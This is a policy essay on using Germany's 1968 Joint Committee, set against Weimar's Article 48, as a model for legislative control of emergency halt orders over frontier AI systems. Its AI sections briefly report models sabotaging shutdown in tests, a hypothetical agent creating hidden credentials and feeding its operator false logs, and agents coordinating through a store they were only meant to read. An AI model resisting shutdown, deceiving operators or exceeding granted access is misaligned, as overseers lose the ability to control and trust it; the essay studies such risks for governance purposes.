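# Germany's 1968 Joint Committee as a Model for Emergency Powers over Frontier AI

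## What emergency clauses do, and where a running AI system can be stopped

An emergency clause is a legal provision that changes who may decide, or what they may do, once someone with the authority declares an emergency. West Germany added an unusual one to its constitution in 1968. If the country comes under armed attack and parliament cannot meet, a Joint Committee takes over parliament's work so that law-making does not fall to the government by default. The committee now has 48 members, drawn from both chambers.

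Legislatures face a similar drafting problem with artificial intelligence. If a government must be able to stop an AI system within hours, it cannot wait for a bill to pass, so the power has to exist beforehand. Can a legislature grant that power in advance and still control it? The question became practical in June 2026, when a US export-control directive led the AI company Anthropic to take two of its models offline for all users. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, found that the directive did not rest on any law made for stopping AI systems. American lawmakers have since proposed several "AI kill switches", but Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, object that nobody has settled who would use them, what they would shut off, or what would justify their use.

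### The checks that an emergency clause removes

In ordinary times a parliament restrains a government by passing and repealing the laws under which ministers act, voting on the budget and questioning ministers. In most parliamentary systems it can also remove them from office. These legislative checks are slow because a bill needs debate, committee work and a majority, often in two chambers. An emergency clause allows faster action by cutting some of these steps.

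When a government can issue binding rules by itself, a divided parliament no longer prevents new law. The government's rules stand because nobody can assemble the majority to repeal them. If the government can also spend without a vote, parliament cannot block a measure by refusing to fund it. Parliament may formally keep the right to question the government and hold votes of no confidence, but these powers are no use to a chamber that cannot meet or that the executive can dissolve, as Germans learned after 1930 under Article 48 of the Weimar constitution.

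Emergency clauses are common. Gerkrath's *Constitutional engineering of State of exception regimes within the European Union* counts only three of the 27 member states without one (Austria, Belgium and Denmark), and those three have other ways to shift law-making to the monarch or president. Gerkrath borrows from the legal scholar David Dyzenhaus a list of choices that every country makes: whether to write the rules down beforehand, whether the executive or the legislature leads, and how closely the courts supervise. The political theorists John Ferejohn and Pasquale Pasquino, whose typology *constitutional designs of emergency provisions* summarises, further distinguish who declares the emergency, who then uses the powers, and who decides that it is over. The law may give all three roles to one person or divide them. In the Roman Republic, for example, a consul named the dictator, whose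 office lapsed after six months at most.

### Four kinds of emergency clause

The broadest kind is decree power, the authority of a president or government to make binding rules without parliament passing a law. Luxembourg's Article 32(4) lets the Grand Duke regulate "in all matters" when a crisis leaves the Chamber of Deputies no time to legislate. The Grand Duke, in practice the government, also establishes that there is no time, so the government controls both the powers and their trigger (the facts and the decision that together bring emergency powers into force). France's Article 16 is stricter, requiring both a serious and immediate threat and an interruption of the regular working of the constitutional bodies.

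A substitute legislature keeps law-making with legislators but shrinks their number to a group that can still assemble. Germany's Joint Committee is the example.

A dormant law is a statute that parliament passes in normal times but whose powers can't be used until a later vote activates them. Germany's 1968 amendments also work this way. Gerkrath explains that a set of federal emergency laws applies only after parliament has formally found that a state of tension or a state of defence exists. Parliament therefore defines the powers before a crisis and has to decide only when to use them during one.

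Agencies also have standing powers that require no vote or national emergency. On March 13, 2019, after two crashes, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) barred the Boeing 737 MAX from flying. The order took effect immediately, though aircraft already in the air could finish their trips. The FAA issued it before anyone had established the cause of the crashes, and Perez notes that it contained no end date. The aircraft returned to service in late 2020, each one only after its operator had made the fixes the FAA specified. Throughout, Congress could still amend the agency's statute, cut its budget or summon its head, and the agency's power covered only aircraft.

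These categories are rough, and countries mix them. *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions* scores constitutions on six elements and sorts them statistically into six clusters, but the rough categories are enough to show the tradeoff for AI. An agency with a standing power can act within hours and can do little harm outside its field, but the drafters have to define that field correctly in advance. They don't have to do this for a decree power, but its holder can use it for almost anything.

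How hard it is to define the field for AI depends on what there is to stop.

### What a frontier AI system consists of

A frontier AI system is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, together with the software and computers that run it. A halt order is a binding official order to stop, slow or withdraw an AI system, or to stop training one. The distinction between model and system matters for any such order. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives OpenAI's GPT-5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as an example of a system, which combines several models with a chat interface, content filters and web access.

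A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training is the long computation that sets them. Running the finished model to produce output is called inference. It happens on servers full of specialised processors, which customers reach through a website or an API (an interface for programmers). Inference needs far less computing power than training. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* that the sites able to run a model are therefore more numerous, smaller and less visible than the sites able to produce one.

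Weights are also a file that people can copy, and some developers publish theirs. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an open-weight model as one whose parameters anyone on the internet can download. A halt order to the developer comes too late for such a model, because anyone with a copy can run it wherever they like. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) write in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* that once weights leak to malicious actors or the public, preventing their use becomes very hard.

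An agent consists of a model and a surrounding program that gives the model access to tools such as a browser, a file system, a code interpreter or a payment service. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats the defining feature of an agent as a loop in which it works through a problem in several steps, tries different strategies and adjusts to the results.

A model can act only through other software. If a user asks it to send an email, it produces a request in text, and the program that holds the email account sends the message. Perez rightly emphasizes this point. In tests, some models have sabotaged attempts to shut them down, but a model's resistance takes effect only if a program carries it out. That program is conventional software, so people can stop it, for example by revoking a password or cutting a connection, whatever text the model produces.

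### Six places to halt an agent

Perez identifies six places at which someone can halt a running agent, and a halt at any of them is partial.

| Place | What a halt achieves | What it leaves running | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | No new output | Instructions that the model has already issued | The model's provider |
| Interfaces to tools and services | The agent loses a tool | The program, which may retry, switch tools or find another route | The company deploying the agent |
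| The server of the agent program | The program stops | The model, for everyone else who uses it; someone can also restart the program elsewhere | The deploying company or its cloud operator |
| The servers of the model | The model answers no requests | The program, with tool calls already under way | The model's provider |
| The processors | Operators lose access to the chips | Chips already installed: export controls govern buying them, not running them | The chip maker or a regulator |
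| The power supply | The machines lose power | Effects elsewhere; the cut may also corrupt the logs that investigators need | The utility or the data centre |

Nothing on this list reverses what the agent has already done outside its own machines. Sent messages can't be taken back, and payments and altered records stand until someone reverses each one. The list is also incomplete. In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents under test coordinated through a shared store of software components that they were only supposed to read. Perez counts that channel as another place where someone could have intervened.

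The model and its servers are nearly the same target when a developer runs its own machines, but they become separate targets once other firms run copies. Colgan and colleagues describe a scenario in which a mid-sized firm licenses a frontier model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it in rented space at a data centre. The licence limits what the firm may build and sell but gives the developer no way to switch the agent off, so an order to the developer would accomplish nothing. The agent also creates credentials that no human has listed and feeds the firm false logs, so the firm does not know that it has anything to stop.

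An official therefore needs some information before issuing a halt order. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez, Ji and colleagues, 2026) suggests asking where the incident comes from, which measure would end it with the least disruption, who has technical control of that measure and how to reach them, and how to check that it worked. Every level has narrow and broad options. A network operator can block one address or many, and a data centre operator can disconnect one chip or the whole building.

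An emergency power that covers only model developers will not reach a system running in a rented data centre. Extending it to every place in the table would also bring in cloud companies, chip makers and electricity utilities, whose other customers have nothing to do with the incident. That broader power is much closer to decree power than to an order grounding one type of aircraft.

Colgan and colleagues place cutting the electricity, the remedy people tend to think of first, last in a series of six escalating steps that begins with monitoring, because it is the costliest and least precise. It may also fail, since data centres in two recent events lost their grid connection and kept running on backup power. Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully cut an escaped system's power quickly, and that if companies refuse to act,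 the realistic route is a court order. For a local system whose location defenders know, Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, makes the task sound simpler in Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?*: "You literally unplug a cable." He calls a stop on a global scale almost impossible. The two accounts are largely compatible, because a building's owner can easily pull a cable but an outside official would find it hard. Neither offers a way to stop an agent that can copy itself to other machines faster than anyone can find it, a case that Colgan and colleagues set aside.

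Some engineers would build a way to stop AI systems into the processors. Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley describes to Hall a chip that stops working unless it receives a fresh message from the authorities every minute. Computing would then continue only as long as somebody kept approving it, so whoever sends the message would have a veto over everything that runs on those chips. That is a lot of power for an office without parliamentary oversight. The technology is also immature. In 2025 Barnett and colleagues put controls of this type in their lowest category of readiness, for ideas without a working prototype, but they saw no technical hurdle to restrictions at the level of the data centre.

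An agent can also be too easy to stop. Perez reports a case in which a stranger changed his display name to match the owner's and told an agent to shut down. The agent deleted its files, handed over its administrative privileges and shut down. Any legal power to halt AI systems needs a way for the recipient to verify quickly that an order is genuine.

### Halting a model, halting training, taking over a developer

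The discussion so far concerns a model in use. In an emergency, a government might want two other things from an AI developer, each requiring a different power.

Halting a deployed model means stopping inference or cutting off access. A delay of hours can matter, and a halt disrupts everyone who relies on the service, possibly including hospitals and utilities. Developers also deploy models internally, so an order worded only to withdraw a model from public use can leave it running inside the company.

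Halting training prevents a capability from being developed. No customer loses a service, and the target is usually a large computing site that is hard to hide. The evidence is weaker, though, because officials must act on a forecast of what the model will be able to do. Legislators can set a trigger in advance at an amount of computing power above which the rules apply. Barnett and colleagues treat restricting post-training, the further training that adapts a finished model, as a separate capacity that authorities need. They add that if dangerous systems already exist, measures against training are largely irrelevant and governments must turn to inference. Bills differ in which stages they cover. By Perez's account, California's S.B. 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut down training runs as well as finished models, while the AI Kill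 Switch Act now before Congress lists measures against systems in operation.

Taking over a developer's systems for state use is different from shutting them down, because the government wants to keep the model running. It needs the weights, the servers and probably the staff, so it needs a law on requisition and compensation. No safety regulator's power to stop a product covers this. In 1952 the US Supreme Court held that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress.

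The takeover is the dangerous power for a parliament worried about its own position, because it gives the executive a capability that a halt order would only take out of use. Barnett and colleagues count extreme surveillance and concentration of power among the main risks of advanced AI. A takeover is also the hardest power to undo. A halt order can end cleanly with a sunset, a date on which a power lapses unless someone renews it, because the company can then switch the model back on or resume training from its last saved copy. But if a ministry has held the weights for three months, giving back the servers does not prove that it kept no copy.

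## Government by decree under Article 48 of the Weimar constitution

Starski, in *Germany*, describes the rules in the 1968 amendments as a deliberate counter-framework to Article 48, the emergency clause of the Weimar constitution, which governed Germany's first republic from August 1919. Article 48 gave the president the power to issue decrees, and presidents invoked it more than 250 times between the wars. The republic survived the first wave of decrees, from 1919 to 1924, but the second, from 1930, pushed the elected parliament, the Reichstag, out of lawmaking. In February 1933 Hitler's government used the same clause to jail its opponents.

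### The five paragraphs

The assembly that wrote the constitution created two centres of power. According to the Deutsches Historisches Museum's *Öffentliche Sicherheit und Ordnung*, the Reichstag was supposed to carry the most weight, but the drafters also wanted a "substitute emperor" as a counterweight to it. Voters elected this president for seven years. He appointed and dismissed the chancellor, commanded the armed forces and could dissolve the Reichstag. Article 48 added the following:

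1. If one of the German states failed to perform its duties under the national constitution or national law, the president could compel it by armed force.
2. If public safety and order were seriously disturbed or endangered, the president could take the measures necessary to restore them, with armed force if required. For this purpose he could temporarily suspend seven basic rights, in whole or in part: personal liberty, the inviolability of the home, the privacy of post and telephone, freedom of opinion and the press, freedom of assembly, freedom of association, and property.
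3. The president had to inform the Reichstag immediately of every such measure, and had to repeal it if the Reichstag demanded this.
4. Where delay was dangerous, a state government could take provisional measures of the same kind on its own territory. The president or the Reichstag could demand their repeal.
5. A national law would settle the details.

Article 48 does not mention a presidential power to make law. Raithel and Strenge (2000), in *Die Reichstagsbrandverordnung*, point out that the drafters had deliberately left out of the constitution a power to legislate by emergency decree, and that Article 48 became a substitute for it. A late change to the article's second paragraph helped. The draft had the president intervening "with the help of the armed forces", and four parties got the assembly to insert "if necessary". After that, a "measure" no longer had to involve soldiers and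 could be, for example, a rule about taxes.

The article also had no procedure for declaring an emergency. Under the older Prussian law on the state of siege, the authorities proclaimed one formally and fixed consequences followed. Government guidelines of late 1919 stated that no such condition existed any more. Jakab argues in *German Constitutional Law and Doctrine on State of Emergency* that because the constitution provided no formal start to an emergency, it had no rule for ending one either. A decree stayed in force until the president withdrew it or the Reichstag demanded its repeal.

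The law promised in the fifth paragraph of Article 48 could have fixed much of this. The cabinet commissioned a draft in June 1919, before the constitution was complete, but nothing came of it. That summer the justice ministry instead wrote a model decree that suspended all seven rights, transferred executive power to the defence minister, set heavy penalties and created special courts. For years officials assembled new decrees from its parts, and Raithel and Strenge conclude that it took the place of the missing law. A later attempt to pass such a law failed largely because President Paul von Hindenburg resisted any limit on his powers.

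### Ebert's decrees, 1919 to 1924

Friedrich Ebert, a Social Democrat, was president until his death in 1925. The historian Morsey (2010), in *Das »Ermächtigungsgesetz« vom 24. März 1933*, counts 136 emergency decrees and six enabling acts between 1919 and 1923. Through an enabling act, parliament authorises the government to legislate, normally for a limited period. The high number is less surprising given that the republic was dealing with armed risings, political murders, the occupation of the Ruhr and hyperinflation.

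Ebert's broadest decrees suspended basic rights and gave executive power to the army. He issued more than a dozen of these by 1921, mostly against far-left unrest and usually for a single district or region. After wide criticism of the military commanders in the spring of 1920, the government began to appoint civilian commissioners in their place.

The Reichstag legislated during two of the larger crises. After the murder of the foreign minister, Walther Rathenau, in June 1922, Ebert issued decrees to protect the republic, and within weeks the Reichstag replaced them with an ordinary statute. In September 1923 he put the whole country under a military emergency, which lasted until the end of February 1924. That autumn and winter the Reichstag passed two enabling acts to deal with the economic crisis. In Stibbe's account, the centrist parties regarded these acts as temporary dictatorship on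 parliament's terms and preferred them to giving the military full powers. In the calmer years that followed, presidents used Article 48 only to cancel older decrees.

Ebert's record is too mixed to show that the clause worked well in responsible hands. A 1916 law guaranteed anyone in preventive detention access to a lawyer and a hearing before a judge by the day after arrest. Ebert's early decrees kept these protections. The nationwide decree of September 1923 dropped them, and the government restored them only three months later, after many complaints and a motion by the Social Democrats. Raithel and Strenge also warn that the republic's survival does not prove that the decrees saved it. Historians have hardly studied how commanders used their powers or how many people they detained, and harsh enforcement may have driven workers towards the Communists. The decrees certainly left behind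 tested legal forms and officials who knew how to use them.

### July 1930

In March 1930 a coalition led by the Social Democrats broke up over how to pay for unemployment insurance. President Hindenburg, a former field marshal elected in 1925, appointed as chancellor Heinrich Brüning of the Catholic Centre Party, who had no majority. Hindenburg also agreed to let Brüning govern by emergency decree (Rosales, 2024, *Constitutionalism and Emergency Rule*). The jurist Otto Kirchheimer argued in an April 1930 newspaper article, "Article 48 – the false way", that the plan distorted the constitution.

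On 16 July the Reichstag rejected a central part of Brüning's bill to cover the budget deficit. Hindenburg put the measures into force the same day by decree, under the second paragraph of Article 48. On the 18th the Reichstag voted to use its right under the third paragraph to demand repeal, and the decree fell. In the same sitting Brüning read out an order from Hindenburg dissolving the Reichstag. On the 26th, with no Reichstag in existence, Hindenburg issued a new and broader decree "to remedy financial, economic and social emergencies".

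Deputies saw the legal problem at the time. The index to the Reichstag's debates, which the Bayerische Staatsbibliothek has put online, lists exchanges over several sittings on the legal conditions for using Article 48, the number of decrees so far and Ebert's use of the article. An empty treasury was not an obvious threat to "public safety and order", but Ebert had already stretched the phrase to cover economic measures, and only the president had to be convinced that it applied.

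The right of repeal had failed because Article 25 let the president dissolve the Reichstag. Elections had to follow within 60 days, and the new chamber had to meet within 30 days of the election. A president could therefore have up to three months in which no body could demand repeal. In 1930 Germans voted on 14 September and the new Reichstag met on 13 October, when the second decree had been in force for 79 days. A standing committee existed between parliaments, but it had only the rights of a committee of inquiry, so it could ask questions about a decree but not end it.

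Deputies considering a repeal vote now knew that they would lose their seats and face the voters in the middle of a depression, and that the decree would come back. Article 25 allowed the president to dissolve the Reichstag only once for the same reason, but a new reason was easy to find. In September 1932 Hindenburg dissolved another newly elected Reichstag, citing the danger that it would demand the repeal of his decree of 4 September. The deputies voted for repeal anyway, by a huge majority, and the government treated the vote as void.

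The 1930 election made matters worse for parliament by raising the Nazis from 12 seats to 107 and the Communists from 54 to 77, in a chamber of 577. The Bayerische Staatsbibliothek's *Ausnahmezustand und Notverordnungen* records three motions in the new Reichstag to repeal the decree of 26 July, one each from the Communists, the Nazis and the right-wing German National People's Party. None succeeded. The Social Democrats had voted for repeal in July, but after the election they tolerated Brüning until his fall in May 1932 because they feared what would replace him.

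Decrees then displaced statutes.

| Year | Emergency decrees | Laws passed by the Reichstag |
|---|---|---|
| 1930 | 5 | 98 |
| 1931 | 42 to 44 | 34 |
| 1932 | 60 to 66 | 5 |

Schneider (1953) gives figures of 98 laws for 1930 and 42 decrees for 1931, and the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Article 48* counts sixty uses in 1932. Other tallies are slightly higher but show the same trend. If anything, these numbers understate the change, because a single decree could cover matters that would otherwise have needed many statutes. The decree of 6 October 1931, for example, covered the economy, public finance and political violence in 32 pages of the law gazette.

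### The takeover of Prussia

Until 1932 presidents had mostly used Article 48 to bypass the Reichstag. On 20 July of that year Hindenburg used it to remove the government of Prussia, a state with about three-fifths of Germany's population and by far its largest police force. The Prussian government, led by the Social Democrat Otto Braun, had lost its majority in April and stayed on as a caretaker. The new national chancellor, Franz von Papen, wanted it out of office. Hindenburg's decree made Papen national commissioner for Prussia with power to dismiss its ministers, and a second decree put Berlin and the surrounding province under military emergency for just under a week.

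The Reichstag could not object, because Hindenburg had dissolved it more than a month earlier. Prussia took the case to the Staatsgerichtshof, the court for constitutional disputes between the nation and the states, which ruled partly for each side on 25 October. It found that Prussia had not neglected its duties, so the first paragraph of Article 48 gave no ground for acting against it. But it accepted that public order had been in danger and that the second paragraph therefore allowed the president to transfer the state's executive powers temporarily to a commissioner. The Prussian ministers kept their titles and the right to represent Prussia in the Reichsrat, the chamber of the states, while Papen kept control of the administration and the police.

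Jakab argues that the provisions were too vague to allow the court to restore the elected cabinet, or at least too vague to force it to. The second claim seems fairer, because the judges could have closely examined whether the condition "seriously disturbed or endangered" was met, but chose to leave the president wide discretion. By October, a new administration had also been running the state for three months, so full restoration would have meant ordering the national government out of offices it already occupied. Hitler's government took away the Prussian ministers' remaining powers on 6 February 1933, again by decree.

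### The Reichstag Fire Decree

Hindenburg appointed Hitler chancellor on 30 January 1933 and dissolved the Reichstag two days later. On the night of 27 February an arsonist set fire to the Reichstag building. By the next evening the cabinet had approved a decree "for the protection of people and state", and Hindenburg had signed it.

Its first section suspended all seven rights listed in Article 48 "until further notice". The second allowed the national government to take over the powers of any state government that failed to take the measures needed for public order. The third required state and local authorities to obey. The remaining sections punished disobedience and introduced the death penalty for offences including high treason and arson.

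Raithel and Strenge show that the Reichstag Fire Decree of February 1933 followed earlier practice, though many histories treat it as a break. Those histories rely mainly on its omission of the 1916 safeguards for people in detention, but Ebert's decree of September 1923 and the Berlin decree of July 1932 had omitted them too. The section suspending basic rights matched the justice ministry's model of 1919, including the words "until further notice". Wilhelm Frick, the Nazi interior minister, told the cabinet that he had modelled the decree on the one of July 1932. The familiar wording made the decree look less alarming, and several newspapers compared it with the emergency of 1923.

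The decree's real novelty was its second section, which let the national government decide for itself, anywhere in the country, that a state had failed, and then step in. Earlier decrees had handed executive power to a named commander or commissioner, usually for a region. Papen, by now vice-chancellor, proposed that the president should decide when a state had failed. When the defence minister disagreed, Papen settled for replacing "interior minister" with "national government" in the text. Frick assured Bavaria that the decree was meant to avoid sending in commissioners, but within weeks the government was using it to force out the remaining non-Nazi state cabinets.

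Papen's coup in Prussia in July 1932 allowed a nationwide emergency to be run under civilian control. Such an emergency depends on the police, and the coup had put the Prussian police under the national government. In February 1933 the Nazis added their own paramilitaries as auxiliaries. Hitler did not need the army, whose leadership he had reason to distrust.

The decree's preamble limited it to "defence against communist acts of violence". Officials soon ignored this limit, arresting Social Democrats as well as Communists, and later invoked the decree against church groups and opponents of vaccination. The suspension of basic rights lasted until 1945.

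### Why the Enabling Act was a different instrument

With such a decree in force, it is not obvious why Hitler wanted anything more. But a decree under Article 48 still needed Hindenburg's signature, and a Reichstag could in theory demand its repeal. The Enabling Act of 24 March 1933 removed both conditions. Its first article, in the English version in German History Sources' *Nazi Enabling Act*, provides that "Laws of the Reich can be passed by the government" alongside the normal procedure, and extends this to the budget and to borrowing. Its second article let those laws depart from the constitution, so long as they left the Reichstag and the Reichsrat in existence as institutions. (The same English version turns this into a right of the two chambers to object, which the German text did not give them.)

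The government wanted to execute Marinus van der Lubbe for the Reichstag fire, but arson did not carry the death penalty when he set it. Hindenburg refused to make the penalty retroactive by decree. On 29 March, five days after the Enabling Act allowed the cabinet to make laws without the president, the cabinet made the penalty retroactive by a law of its own.

Because the act changed the constitution, it needed a two-thirds majority in the Reichstag. According to Morsey, the government barred all 81 Communist deputies and changed the rules of procedure so that missing deputies could count as present, in case a boycott deprived the chamber of a quorum. The rule change proved unnecessary, because 94 of the 120 Social Democrats came and voted no, while the others were already in prison or exile. The 72 Centre Party deputies, who understood what they were voting for, supplied the votes Hitler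 lacked after he made them promises about how he would use the act.

The Enabling Act was to lapse on 1 April 1937, or earlier if a different government took office. A Reichstag made up entirely of Nazis extended it in 1937 and again in 1939, and Hitler extended it by his own decree in 1943. An expiry date gives little protection if the government it limits can also determine who votes on renewal.

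The two instruments therefore failed differently. Under Article 48, the president acted and parliament could not enforce its objection. In March 1933, a parliament already missing some of its members gave away its own power under threat. Better drafting of Article 48 might have prevented the first failure, but it is much less clear that it could have prevented the second.

### Bad drafting or no majority

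Historians and lawyers have argued ever since about how much of the disaster to blame on the clause. One tradition, usually associated with the American political scientists Frederick Watkins and Clinton Rossiter, focuses on how it was drafted. Rossiter's *Constitutional Dictatorship* (1948) accepts that democracies need emergency powers and sets conditions for them. Two of these, neither of which Article 48 met, are that the people who will use the powers should not decide that an emergency exists, and that emergency rule should not begin without specific provision for ending it.

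The rival explanation is that no clause could have worked without a parliamentary majority willing to govern. The Social Democrats, Communists, Nazis and many nationalists who voted together in July 1930 agreed on repealing the decree but not on what should replace it. By July 1932 the Nazis and Communists together held more than half the seats. Rosales gives weight to both explanations, describing the overuse of decrees as a vicious circle but also noting that the growth of anti-parliamentary parties left the Reichstag in gridlock. The Holocaust Memorial Museum similarly concludes that Article 48 drastically weakened the republic but did not bring it down alone.

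These explanations imply different outcomes if the constitution had required the Reichstag to declare the emergency, made decrees expire after a few weeks and forbidden dissolution while a decree was in force. If the drafting was to blame, the crisis of July 1930 would have ended on the 18th with the fall of the decree, and Brüning would have had to bargain with the Social Democrats or make way for someone who could. If the missing majority was to blame, the decree would still have fallen, but the deficit would have remained and no other budget would have passed. Cabinets would have resigned one after another until a president or a general acted without any legal basis.

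The second prediction is plausible. In late 1932 Papen wanted to break the constitution openly and rule with the army's support. He gave up the plan after an army study doubted whether the troops could enforce a state of emergency. A tighter Article 48 would not have deterred him, because he was already planning to ignore it.

For 1930, though, the drafting explanation seems stronger. In the Reichstag that Hindenburg dissolved that July, the Nazis and Communists together had 66 of 491 seats, about 13 per cent. The parties of the coalition that broke up in March still held a majority and could have governed if they had agreed, but decree power made agreement less urgent. The September election took that majority away and gave the Nazis and Communists 184 of 577 seats, almost a third. Decree power also meant that Brüning did not need to offer the Social Democrats much, and after September they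 could let unpopular measures through without having to vote for them. So the clause helped to destroy the majority, and without a majority governments had to rely on decrees. By the summer of 1932, a better clause could at most have slowed the collapse and made the breach of law visible.

A well-drafted emergency clause can therefore protect a working parliament, but it can't create a majority or make members willing to use parliament's powers.

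### The Weimar failure points

This history shows six weaknesses in Article 48 against which any later emergency clause can be checked. The 1968 amendments address most of them directly, partly through the Joint Committee.

1. One person judged and acted. The president decided whether order was in danger and then chose the measures. A minister had to countersign, but the president appointed and dismissed the government. The jurist Carl Schmitt, for whom the sovereign is whoever decides on the exception, used this very power as an example.

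2. The emergency was undefined. "Public safety and order" covered an armed rising in 1920, a budget deficit in 1930 and the removal of a state government in 1932. The law that might have narrowed the phrase never came.

3. There was no time limit. Rights could be suspended only "temporarily", but no date or event ended the suspension. Under an automatic sunset, the president would have had to find support for continuing a decree. Under Article 48 his opponents had to find a majority to stop it.

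4. The president could dissolve the body that checked him. The Reichstag's right to demand repeal was strong on paper and needed only a simple majority. It was useless for up to three months after each dissolution, and the president chose when those months began.

5. Decrees replaced ordinary lawmaking. The article authorised "measures", and governments used it to enact budgets and long-term economic policy. Each such decree weakened the parties' reasons to compromise on a statute, and by 1932 the Reichstag was passing five laws a year.

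6. The courts deferred. In the Prussian case the judges reviewed whether the state had broken its duties, but largely accepted the president's view of the danger. They also ruled three months after the event, when Papen's officials were already running the ministries.

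## The Joint Committee of 1968: a small substitute for parliament

The drafters of the Basic Law, West Germany's constitution of 1949, knew what had happened under Article 48 and ended up with almost no emergency provisions. An early draft would have let the federal government issue decrees with the consent of the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the state governments. In May 1949 the assembly's main committee removed this provision without giving a reason.

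The most far-reaching emergency powers in West Germany therefore belonged to foreign governments. Under a treaty of 1954, the United States, Britain and France kept their existing rights to protect their troops stationed there until German law gave German authorities equivalent powers. The three countries already used these rights to monitor some of West Germany's post and telephone traffic, and in a crisis they could have claimed far more power with the German government's consent. But the government admitted in the reasons for its final draft, printed in the Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Ergänzung des Grundgesetzes* (1967), that the treaty did not leave it free to refuse as it liked. Ending these foreign powers was one of the main aims of the amendments, which needed a two-thirds majority in both the Bundesrat and the Bundestag, the elected chamber.

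### How decree power dropped out

The government's draft of 1960 resembled Article 48, except that parliament had to vote first. The draft allowed the Bundestag to declare an emergency by simple majority. The government could then issue decrees in place of statutes and restrict five basic rights, including free expression and assembly, further than the constitution normally allows. Gerhard Schröder, the interior minister (not the later chancellor of the same name), told the Bundestag that an emergency was "the hour of the executive". He argued that a whole body of rules might be needed within hours, and that no committee, however small, could debate it in that time.

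The Bundesrat responded with the first proposal for an emergency committee, with half its members from each chamber, to take over when parliament could not meet. The government objected that this would slow everything down. By 1963 it had accepted a committee, but its new draft also kept decree power. *Schriftlicher Bericht des Rechtsausschusses* (Benda, 1965) reports that the Bundestag's legal committee then spent more than 150 hours on the text. Most of its members still thought the government needed decree power, but they gave it up because they did not expect two thirds of the Bundestag to vote for it. Their opponents held that either the full parliament or an emergency parliament must be available even in war, and that deputies could pass most of the necessary laws in peacetime.

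The Joint Committee owes its central role partly to principle and partly to a shortage of votes. Schröder had a point about speed, and the legal committee tried to address it by proposing that the Joint Committee discuss emergency bills in advance, so that it could put them into force very quickly. If the Joint Committee could not meet, the government could have applied those bills provisionally. In 1965, this version also failed to get a two-thirds majority.

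### Five days in a bunker

On 17 October 1966, almost 1,500 people travelled from Bonn to an unfinished government bunker in the Ahr valley for Fallex 66, a NATO exercise that the government also used to test its planned amendments. Franke (2024), in *Vom Bunker ins Grundgesetz*, describes how 34 Bundestag deputies and 15 state delegates acted as a Joint Committee that did not yet exist in law. Benda, a Christian Democrat who later became president of the Constitutional Court, chaired it, and Helmut Schmidt, a future chancellor, was a member. The state of Hesse refused to take part.

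Fighting had not yet begun in the scenario, so the planners had to invent a reason why the Bundestag could not act. They assumed it had moved out of Bonn for safety and only 190 deputies had reached the new site, too few for a quorum. The committee had met ten times by Friday noon. Its business included declaring the emergency, passing laws to secure supplies, and deciding whether to approve the use of anti-aircraft missiles with nuclear warheads.

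The government was pleased with the result. Its 1967 draft no longer contained decree power, and the Bundestag paper cites Fallex 66 as the reason Germany could do without it. The five-day exercise was weak evidence for that conclusion, because the members had already met six times and drove to the bunker in ordinary traffic. Franke also reports complaints from military officers, some members of the government and especially NATO that the committee caused delay. It held up some NATO plans and prevented consent to others. Supporters of parliamentary control could take this as a sign that the committee worked.

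The deputies went home on 21 October, and the military continued without them. In the next phase of the exercise, a three-day nuclear exchange devastated Europe, with Germany at its centre. According to Franke, the planners in NATO and the defence ministry had kept parliament out of this phase because they expected deputies to object to nuclear weapons on German soil. The exercise is decent evidence that legislators with some warning can assemble, debate and refuse, but it also suggests that an executive in a hurry may look for a way to leave them out.

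### The protests and the vote

In December 1966 the Christian Democrats and Social Democrats formed a coalition with about nine tenths of the seats in the Bundestag, which gave the plan the votes it needed. Outside parliament the plan remained deeply unpopular, especially with trade unions and students. On 11 May 1968 some 50,000 people demonstrated against it in Bonn. Many of them feared a new Article 48, and the unions also feared for the right to strike. Benda records that the Social Democrats on the legal committee had shared part of this worry and thought that a general duty to do civilian work for defence could undermine the rights of employees and unions.

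The final text forbids using the main emergency powers against strikes over pay and working conditions. It also gives all Germans a right to resist anyone who tries to abolish the constitutional order, if no other remedy is available. On 30 May 1968 the Bundestag passed the amendments by 384 votes to 100, more than the 331 votes it needed. The Bundesrat agreed in June, and the Allied rights lapsed when the amendments took effect.

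### Who sits on the committee

Each state sends one member to the Joint Committee, and the Bundestag sends twice as many members as all the states together. West Germany had eleven states, counting Berlin, so the committee began with 33 members. The Bundestag's *The Joint Committee* explains that the committee grew with German unification. Germany now has 16 states, so the committee has 48 members, 32 from the Bundestag and 16 from the Bundesrat. The Bundesrat had wanted half of the seats, but the government refused because the Bundestag has the larger role in making laws and alone elects the chancellor.

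*Article 53a of the Basic Law* requires the Bundestag to fill its share of the seats in proportion to the strength of the parties. This was a late improvement on the government's draft, under which the Bundestag would have chosen its delegates by a two-thirds majority. The coalition of the time was large enough to take all 22 seats that way. Under the proportional rule, the Free Democrats, then the only opposition party, could expect about two.

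The Bundestag's delegates may not belong to the federal government. Many German ministers are also deputies, so without this rule cabinet members could have voted on the cabinet's own requests. A third of the committee still comes from state governments, because it is drawn from the Bundesrat, where only members of those governments can sit.

In the Bundesrat, each state casts its votes as a block on the instructions of its cabinet, and the largest states have twice as many votes as the smallest. On the Joint Committee, each state delegate has one vote and takes no instructions. According to the 1967 Bundestag paper, this is because the committee must be able to decide at any time, without waiting for the state cabinets. Having one vote each also means that Bremen, with about 700,000 people, counts for as much as North Rhine-Westphalia, with about 18 million.

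Both chambers name their committee members in peacetime. This saves time and prevents a government from having a committee assembled to suit a particular crisis. The president of the Bundestag chairs the committee.

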